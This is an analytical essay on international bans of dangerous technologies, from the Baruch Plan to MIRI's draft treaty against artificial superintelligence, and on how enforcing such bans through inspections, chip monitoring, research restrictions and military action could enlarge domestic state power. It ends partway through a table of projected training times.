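# International Bans on Dangerous Technologies and Their Effects on State Power at Home

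## Bans, enforcement and the ways they can change a state

Since 1946, arms control has faced the question of whether a government can help enforce a worldwide ban on a technology without gaining lasting power over its own people. Most states have since outlawed chemical and biological weapons, and most have renounced nuclear ones. Some researchers now want a similar ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Critics of such proposals worry less about the ban than about the people who would enforce it. They expect surveillance to spread and emergency rule to become permanent. Defenders answer that law can keep the powers narrow, and that an unrestrained race to build the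 technology would concentrate power more.

An enforced ban is an international prohibition on a technology, backed by verification and by penalties for violators. A promise alone does not qualify, which excludes the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which states agreed not to use poison gas in war but appointed no inspectors and set no penalties.

### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement usually starts with paperwork and moves towards force, although states skip steps and sometimes return to earlier ones. Each member first declares what it holds and where. To find this out, its government requires domestic firms and laboratories to report to it. Officials then inspect the sites and compare what they find with the declaration. Most inspections are routine, but some are challenge inspections, made at short notice to sites that another state suspects. Export controls keep materials, machines and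 know-how from possible violators by requiring sellers to apply for a licence.

If a state violates a ban it has joined, or stays outside the ban and builds the banned technology, other states can impose sanctions that cut off its trade, its banks or its officials' travel. They can also stop ships, aircraft or lorries on the way and seize the cargo, which is called interdiction, or sabotage equipment or software in secret. The most severe response is a military strike, such as Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which Israel decided on alone and carried out without a United Nations mandate. Militarised enforcement is the use or threat of armed force, sabotage or seizure to stop a violation, and does not include inspection or sanctions.

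These steps require different powers at home. Declarations and inspections affect many people, but mostly only slightly. A factory manager, for example, fills in forms and lets in an inspector. A strike or an act of sabotage may affect no citizen of the attacking state, but it depends on secret intelligence and an executive that can act quickly. A ban can therefore look harmless if one counts only the people it inconveniences and ignores who decides to use force.

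### Measuring state power

State power here means what a government can do to people under its rule. It has four measures, and outsiders can look for evidence of each.

| Measure | What it covers | A sign of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | What the government can learn about people and firms without their consent | A new law lets officials search premises or records without a judge's warrant |
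| Secrecy | What the government can withhold, or forbid others to publish | Officials classify research that private scientists did without public money |
| Coercion | What the government can punish or compel | Prosecutors jail people for conduct that was lawful before the ban |
| Executive freedom from legislatures and courts | What leaders can do without a vote or a judgment | A president orders an attack, or renews an emergency, without asking the legislature |

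One of these signs on its own proves little, since a government may widen its searches because of terrorism or drugs and cite the ban as a convenient reason. Attributing the change to the ban requires comparing the state with itself before it joined, or with a similar state that stayed out. Emergency powers, which a government may use only while a declared or assumed emergency lasts, are meant to grow and then shrink, so their level some years after the crisis is better evidence than their level at its height.

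The measures can also move in opposite directions. A government that opens its laboratories to foreign inspectors gives up some secrecy, but it may have to pass an intrusive search law to let them in.

### Enforcing, member and targeted states

The effects a state bears depend on its role. An enforcing state punishes violations by imposing sanctions, stopping ships or dropping bombs. A member state carries out the ban at home by passing laws and admitting inspectors. A targeted state is one that others punish. A state can have more than one role. The United States admits chemical weapons inspectors as a member and sanctions other countries as an enforcer. Iraq in the 1990s was both a member of the main nuclear treaty and the target of sanctions tied to its disarmament.

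The evidence differs for enforcing, member and targeted states. For enforcing states, it consists largely of executive orders, votes on war and court rulings. Much of it is American because the United States has done so much of the enforcing, so conclusions drawn from it may reflect the American presidency as much as the effects of bans. For member states, the evidence comes from statutes and lawsuits, which are easiest to study where courts are independent and governments publish what they do. Targeted states are often closed, so researchers have to rely on statistics across many countries. Cause and effect are hard to separate in these statistics, since repressive governments attract sanctions and sanctions may also make governments more repressive.

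### The treaties and the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It allows five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while they promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they must accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

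The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a permanent body in The Hague, inspects military sites and ordinary chemical plants, and any member can request a challenge inspection of another. Each member must also make the banned acts crimes under its own law.

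The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the Security Council. The convention is a useful comparison because it shows what a ban requires of a state when there are no inspectors.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the fifteen-member Security Council can declare a threat to peace, impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and authorise military force. Any of its five permanent members, which are also the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons, can veto such a decision. In practice, the veto shields those five and their close allies from the Council's penalties.

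### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first serious attempt at an enforced ban on nuclear weapons would have gone further than any of these treaties. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then US under secretary of state, proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials of atomic energy and run every dangerous plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the committee left out enforcement because it did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to negotiate at the United Nations, added enforcement to the plan.

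Baruch set out his version in a speech on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch argued that this monopoly would make inspection easier, because if nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding one would prove a violation and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended. Beyond that, he wanted as little interference as possible with private and state business. But he conceded that the line between dangerous and harmless work was "not hard and fast", and he expected the Authority to keep revising it. Critics of enforced bans have good reason to note this, because a body that helps to define its own remit can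 widen it.

Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, wilfully interfering with the Authority and running a dangerous project without its licence. He suggested that individuals could answer for such acts, as at the Nuremberg trials. Above all, he wanted no permanent member of the Security Council to have a veto to protect a violator, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. A president could make the same argument against waiting for a legislature to debate.

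Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by prohibiting the bomb first and settling the details of control afterwards. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he agreed that violators must not go unpunished, but insisted that the five permanent members decide on sanctions unanimously, as the Charter required. He was open to an inspection body making some decisions by majority. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a press report in Papers Past, paraphrases him as warning weeks later that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs.

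By then the plan had no real chance. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had endorsed it at the end of December 1946 with ten votes, the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions against taking Moscow's counter-proposals as a sign that it wanted a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

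American commitment was weak too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that by mid-1946 the United States had lost any hope it had in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda. The terms also favored the United States, which would have kept its bombs until late in the process, while the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its facilities early. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, but they most stress a cause that better diplomacy would not have removed. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet leadership like a threat to its existence, because inspectors might find targets for a preventive attack and openness itself could unsettle the regime. The usual fear is that enforcement will give a state more power over its people, but the Soviet government ruled through secrecy and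 risked losing such power by letting inspectors in.

The dispute over the veto may have mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that cooperation at the United Nations would collapse if a great power broke the treaty, whatever the voting rules were. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, added that the other signatories would then be free to take any action they saw fit, including declaring war. The commission itself came close to admitting this. Its recommendations, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, included the idea that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the Charter.

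Some Americans were ready to go that far without any treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe list generals, columnists and intellectuals who favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. One of them, the military analyst George Eliot, proposed an ultimatum in 1949: accept the Baruch Plan, or the United States would use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities. Within three years, a plan for inspection and licensing had become, for at least one influential analyst, a reason for nuclear attack. The war-weary public did not support the idea, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. The episode offers almost no evidence about life inside a member state, since the Authority never opened an office or inspected a plant.

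### Where the two sides part

Critics and defenders of enforced bans disagree about whether enforcement powers can stay narrow. The answer depends largely on how hard the banned technology is to make. A nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large and costly effort can produce, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of plants. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He thinks a government trying to keep such bombs from its citizens would resort to paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Defenders of a ban on superintelligence consider it closer to the uranium case, because the most advanced AI systems need thousands of specialised chips. Critics doubt that it will remain so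 hard to build as chips spread and methods improve.

A second dispute is over whether the powers used to enforce a ban ever end. When a war ends, a legislature has at least an opportunity to ask for its authority back. A ban offers no similar opportunity, because it is working when nothing happens, and a government can always credit its powers for that. Critics also cite the ratchet effect, the claim that state power that grows in a crisis does not return to its earlier level afterwards. Defenders think that expiry dates and courts can end the powers without an event like the end of a war.

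The two sides also compare an enforced ban with different alternatives. Critics tend to compare it with ordinary peacetime government, and by that standard almost any new inspectorate is a loss. Defenders compare it with a race to develop the technology. Scher and colleagues grant that their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course opens more. It is hardest to test what would happen to state power without a ban, because nobody can observe the same period both with and without one. The early nuclear era is an example of the case without a ban. The United States created its own Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946, while the talks on international control were still going on. The world's stock of nuclear weapons then grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and whatever secrecy and executive power grew up around those weapons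 did so without an enforced ban.

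## What a proposed ban on superintelligence would require of governments

Scher and colleagues published their draft ban on superintelligence in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for negotiators to rework, describe many of its numbers as guesses, and admit that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. The draft is still precise enough to show which powers a government would need at home to comply.

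The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, classify research and adjust technical limits, subject to a veto by either country. If delay posed a security risk, the body's director-general could change a limit for up to thirty days without waiting for the Council. Other states could join and make recommendations, but the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. They might then have to enforce, on their own citizens, rules that the United States and China had rewritten.

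### Training runs and chips

An AI model learns through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its performance. The draft sets compute thresholds, which limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission and monitoring. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

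The ban would cover work that companies already do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using those models. A developer who wanted to train a new one in the monitored range would have to hand over all the code, open all the data to inspection, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause. A government would therefore need a licensing law and the power to make a company show foreign officials data that might include medical records or trade secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from taking any of this data away.

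Training runs are hard to detect from outside, so the draft mainly controls hardware. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, with one equal to the power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals could afford that, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university lab.

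The limit of 16 H100s is consistent with the training thresholds. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so sixteen perform 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, takes about a week, and a run of 10^24, where the ban begins, takes two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could secretly complete a run in the monitored range, but a run in the banned range would take impractically long. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in under three hours.

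Governments would first have to find the clusters of chips. Large data centres are easy to find because satellites can detect their buildings, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they rely on police methods for these. Owners would have to report their chips, and authorities would check the reports against suppliers' sales records, interview technicians, inspect premises and run sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips. The state might make owners move a small cluster into a larger data centre, but they would keep their property and could use it remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

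Article V of the draft gives each state 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but according to an appendix, the smallest ones would take two years. A government that tried to meet the 120-day deadline would have a reason to search more aggressively than the appendix's timeline would require.

Once the chips were in place, they would be monitored continuously, possibly with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. If inspectors could not rule out banned uses, the owner would have to turn the chips off. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator already keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors present. Unlike those inspectors, many of the chip inspectors would not work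 for the government of the country they were inspecting. The draft also allows less physical access to sites that matter for national security, so a private firm could face closer inspection than an intelligence agency.

Chip factories would come under similar control. The Technical Body would track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any sale would need its approval, even within one country. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could cap total production. Most governments with a chip industry already license some exports, but they would also have to license domestic sales and be able to close a production line.

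A stricter ban would require less monitoring. If governments destroyed all AI chips and closed the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild it, which would give other states time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because existing AI systems are useful, but their approach requires permanent monitoring and would give other states much less warning if one decided to break the agreement.

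### Research and the people who do it

Limits on hardware alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. The smallest cluster that governments had to monitor would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so if the trend continued, ordinary PCs would reach the monitoring threshold in about five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research partly to avoid surveillance of the general public.

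Article VIII would restrict four kinds of work. The first is any improvement in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence, or greatly reduce the computation needed to reach it. The others are methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The Technical Body would divide restricted research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one, which they would have to prevent. It could also move the boundary between them.

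The ban would forbid anyone to conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Governments would therefore need the power to punish speech, such as a professor's lecture, about a subject that universities now teach openly. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear secrecy as a precedent, and concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Article IX requires every member to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce these rules. The agency would keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what is prohibited and impose penalties. It would also need a secure way to receive and contain accidental discoveries. The commentary says that penalties may need to be severe. A footnote suggests that states could explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at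 humanity's expense.

Foreign officials would check the agency's work. American and Chinese interviewers could question people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on something close to them, and the researcher's own government could observe the interviews to prevent misconduct. Inspectors could monitor where these people were employed. Auditors from the two countries could work permanently inside organisations that used to do AI research or whose projects closely resembled banned research. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have let inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts. It restricted more research than the November draft does, including any work on AI paradigms beyond machine learning.

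How many people this would affect depends on which neighbouring fields officials include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six companies' models, then raised the total to account for firms such as Anthropic, which publish too little to count. They think only hundreds of these people are critical to the most advanced systems. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million, most of them outside the core technical staff. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

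Scher and colleagues think surveillance could stay limited mainly because an agency could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people. But the ban on teaching and publishing would apply to everyone, including people the agency did not watch. The figure of 5,000 also fits people who train large models better than it fits someone trying out a new approach on a home computer. Scher and colleagues admit that such a project might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, and could escape foreign intelligence. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, given three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

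### Informants, intelligence and inspections

The proposed ban would rely partly on informants. Article X would require members to protect anyone who, in good faith, gave credible information about a violation. Members could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison informants for such reports, and non-disclosure agreements would not apply to protected reports. Members would also have to offer asylum to informants and their families. The protection covers public officials, so a civil servant could report a secret government project to a foreign power without committing a crime. A government that complied would gain power to suppress research but lose some control over its secrets.

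The draft leaves most of the detection to national intelligence services. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the Technical Body learned. No member could interfere with another's satellites and other remote sensors, or hide things from them. Members could spy on countries outside the agreement but would not have to.

The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website gave more of this work to an international agency under a council of fifteen states. Relying more on secret services makes the plan more acceptable to the two leading powers, which would hardly trust an outside body with their security. However, courts and legislatures find secret services harder to supervise than a treaty inspectorate with published procedures.

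A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the host state would have 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit. To comply, a government would need a law that opened private premises to inspection within 24 hours and let foreign officials search people in its territory.

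The Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Since the United States and China would be its first members, either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution against itself. In the fifteen-member version, a majority vote would have been enough.

MIRI has changed other parts of the plan. In his August 2025 talk, Scher put the limit on unmonitored clusters at eight H100-equivalents, half the later figure. That lower limit would have brought more small owners under the rules. MIRI's May 2026 summary kept the November thresholds, and Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings that July.

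### The use of force

Article XII provides for militarised enforcement, which it calls "Protective Actions". Any member could take one if it had credible evidence that a state or another actor was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. The target could be inside or outside the agreement. The acting state would not have to prove what the target intended, because the definitions treat any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Baruch had wanted a similar simplification for atomic plants. This broad definition makes violations easier to establish, but a company that trained an oversized model for a harmless purpose would also count as a threat to humanity.

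The draft permits cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and attacks that disable or destroy AI hardware and its supporting facilities. Any such action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Unless time is short, states should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, but they would not need the Council's permission to act. The draft bases the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence against an armed attack, and extends it to pre-emptive action against AI development.

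Other limits would apply during and after the action. A state could not use it as a pretext to take territory or change a regime, and would have to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". As soon as security allowed, it would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop. The action would end when the coalition certified that the threat was gone, when the target surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the acting state decided that the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Afterwards, the Executive Council would review the action and could call for sanctions or other measures if it found the force unjustified.

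One great power could therefore block the inspection of a suspected data centre by objecting, but a single member could still bomb it without a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that written rules deter violators and make misuse less likely. They also set short deadlines for disputes, with 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, because they hope states will wait for a ruling. A government that attacked would need secret intelligence and the ability to order an attack at short notice. Article XII does not require it to consult its legislature.

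In 2023, before the draft appeared, Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. He and Soares repeat the argument in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect most governments to join a ban willingly once they understand that superintelligence would kill its makers too. But they accept that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power, and a 5 per cent chance of everyone's death, might take the risk. They would support limited military action against such a government, and even war if it escalated.

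That argument depends on their estimate of the danger. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, a war to prevent it may be the lesser harm. But enforcement would have to deter governments that think the danger is much smaller, and they will see an attack on their data centres as aggression. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has presented the agreement as a defensive military coalition, which assumes that its members already agree on the threat.

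Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the method has worked before, citing the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty gives members no right to bomb one another, and the Security Council had not authorised the attack. The strike is better evidence that a powerful state will use force on its own judgement than that a treaty can regulate such force. Scher and colleagues also cite the Iran strikes, but warn that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

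An agreement could omit a clause on force, as the draft's commentary notes similar treaties often do. MIRI also outlines a gradual path whose early steps need much less coercion. The United States and China would first start tracking chips at home and promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of major training runs. These steps would need reporting rules but no research ban or embedded auditors. MIRI sees them as preparation for the full agreement, though, and does not think they would be enough. Scher and colleagues reject both a licensing system and a joint international project as substitutes, because regulators do not know how to make superintelligence safe either.

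### Leaving the agreement and ending it

A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to approved control abroad or make them permanently unusable, even if they belonged to private companies. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions for withdrawal go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. A newly elected government that wanted to leave the agreement to end domestic surveillance would first have to use that surveillance to collect the country's chips.

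The agreement has no expiry date. Members would review it every three years, but its restrictions would stay until the danger had passed, which the authors think could take decades. They leave the conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate. One possibility is years of success in making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, wide agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. These are matters of judgement, and the Executive Council could change the agreement only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after the other no longer thought it necessary. Governments could add expiry dates to their own enforcement laws, but the draft does not call for this.

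The duties differ widely in how many people they would affect. The figures below are Scher and colleagues' own estimates and limits.

| Duty | Domestic power required | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or monitor large training runs | License training; make developers show code and data to foreign inspectors | AI developers, including some university groups |
| Move clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities | Compel declarations; obtain sales records; search premises; run stings; relocate or buy chips | Owners of hardware worth more than about $500,000 |
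| Control the making and sale of AI chips | License domestic sales and exports; cap output; close unmonitored production | Companies with about a million employees, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers |
| Verify how chips are used | Admit resident inspectors and cameras; order chips switched off | Data-centre operators and their customers |
| Stop prohibited research | Punish research, teaching and publication; interview researchers; monitor their jobs; place auditors in organisations | About 5,000 people at leading AI companies; about 70,000 if officials include everyone who attends top conferences |
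| Protect whistleblowers | Override secrecy contracts; prevent retaliation; grant asylum | Anyone with evidence of a violation, and their families |
| Admit challenge inspections | Open private sites within 24 hours; let foreign officials inspect people and vehicles | People at up to 20 sites a year in each state |
| Carry out Protective Actions, if a state chooses to | Gather secret intelligence; order sabotage, seizure or strikes at short notice | Few citizens at home; people at or near the targets |
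| Give up AI hardware on withdrawal | Seize, export or disable private chips and chip-making equipment | Owners and users of every covered cluster |

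## The argument that a lasting ban needs a police state

The draft agreement would leave home computers unmonitored, and its restrictions could last for decades. Some critics think no government could enforce the restrictions for that long without monitoring home computers. They expect advanced AI to become so cheap to build that a ban would survive only in a police state, one that watches and coerces its population with little legal restraint. Much of their case comes from Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is a qualified argument for more surveillance.

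### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

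The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation if they could, even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom considers other remedies before policing. He thinks halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would achieve little, because one determined person might be enough to cause the destruction. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. That leaves policing that can stop almost anyone before they act, and global governance that can bind states. If a single attack could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor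 its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would endanger everyone else, and Bostrom thinks other states would have grounds for complaint. A worldwide ban on such a technology would therefore put the most pressure on the states with the strongest legal limits on surveillance.

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a device he ironically calls the "freedom tag". Everyone wears one around the neck, and its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the recording, questions the wearer, or sends police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can observe them. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He expects the public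 would support it after a few great cities had been destroyed, but might never support it otherwise.

Bostrom warns that a system like this could help despots survive rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government under a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would expose its mistakes. States could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom calls that "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody activates it. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance and civil liberties, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez thought that even after years of lawful use, the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom hopes that designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent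 bodies to consent before anyone used the system. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

The freedom tag, Bostrom's hypothetical wearable surveillance device, fits AI less well than critics imply. He designed it for technologies that would let any individual cause mass destruction. He treats a race to build superintelligence as a different problem, in which a few powerful actors have strong reasons to take risks with everyone's lives. He doubts that watching citizens would help much with that problem, and suspects it could worsen conflict between states. The policing he defends is also meant for acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, such as destroying a city. Training a language model does not draw that level of opposition. His case for the tag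 applies to AI only if ordinary people can build dangerous systems.

### From a temporary pause to a police state

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) argued that a lasting ban on advanced AI could eventually require a police state. He wrote it for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He considered a ban with no fixed end that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as systems that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He put the chance of such a ban at 10 to 50 per cent.

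A ban could last even if governments intended it to be temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany introduced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett expects governments to extend a pause on AI by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Computing power would also keep growing during the pause, so AI might improve very suddenly if governments lifted it and developers could use all that power at once. That would give cautious officials another reason to wait.

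A long ban would have to hold against governments tempted to break it. Barnett thinks a country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares the temptation to break the ban with the temptation to become a tax haven, and tax havens survive although most governments would like to abolish them. He infers that a ban lasting long enough would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join. The comparison understates what enforcers could do, since no one threatens tax havens with military attack, while the draft agreement would let members attack a violator's data centres, but anyone who defends the ban on those grounds concedes that it depends on force.

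As training became cheaper, enforcers would also have to deal with companies, then small groups, then individuals. Barnett points out that the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses about 12 watts, so human-level intelligence does not inherently need a data centre. Once someone had trained such a system, others could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices. Small teams find many of the methods that make training cheaper, so enforcers would also have to stop ideas from spreading. Barnett concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain the ban for more than a few decades, though he calls the conclusion uncertain.

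Barnett would accept a police state if it were the only way to avert a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe fell far short. This was partly because GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, seemed to understand and act on most of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. But GPT-4 was too weak to do much harm even if it behaved badly, so it offers little evidence about a system that could. Barnett also fears that a culture of distrust would outlast the ban. He cites eastern Germans, who still vote for socialist politicians more often than western Germans do. This shows that decades of communist rule can have a lasting effect on politics, but voting socialist in a free election is not totalitarian.

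One commenter on Barnett's essay thought that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had been very influential in the twentieth century. His reply shows that such governments are common, but not that a ban on AI would create one. If the commenter is right, a lasting ban is more likely to collapse than to produce a police state. Collapse would still be a serious objection to the ban, but it would frighten defenders of civil liberties much less.

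### How quickly training could become cheaper

Barnett based his cost argument on an estimate that training a human-level system might eventually take only 10^24 FLOP, which he priced at around $1 million in 2023. The draft agreement would ban training at the same level. By mid-2025, some models had already been trained with more compute than that, but none could do nearly all human intellectual work, so the estimate depends on algorithms improving a great deal.

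Cheaper hardware and better algorithms could bring the cost down. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, according to Barnett. If a ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, continued progress could restore the old price within a decade. Algorithms have improved faster. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year for AI in general.

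If a capability takes 10^24 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the requirement would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). If it fell by a factor of six each year, that would take about 2.6 years. The table shows how long the same training run would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored.

| Years from now | Run time if the requirement falls 3 times a year | Run time if it falls 6 times a year |
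|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 80 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days |
| 4 | 9 days | 13 hours |
| 5 | 3 days | 2 hours |

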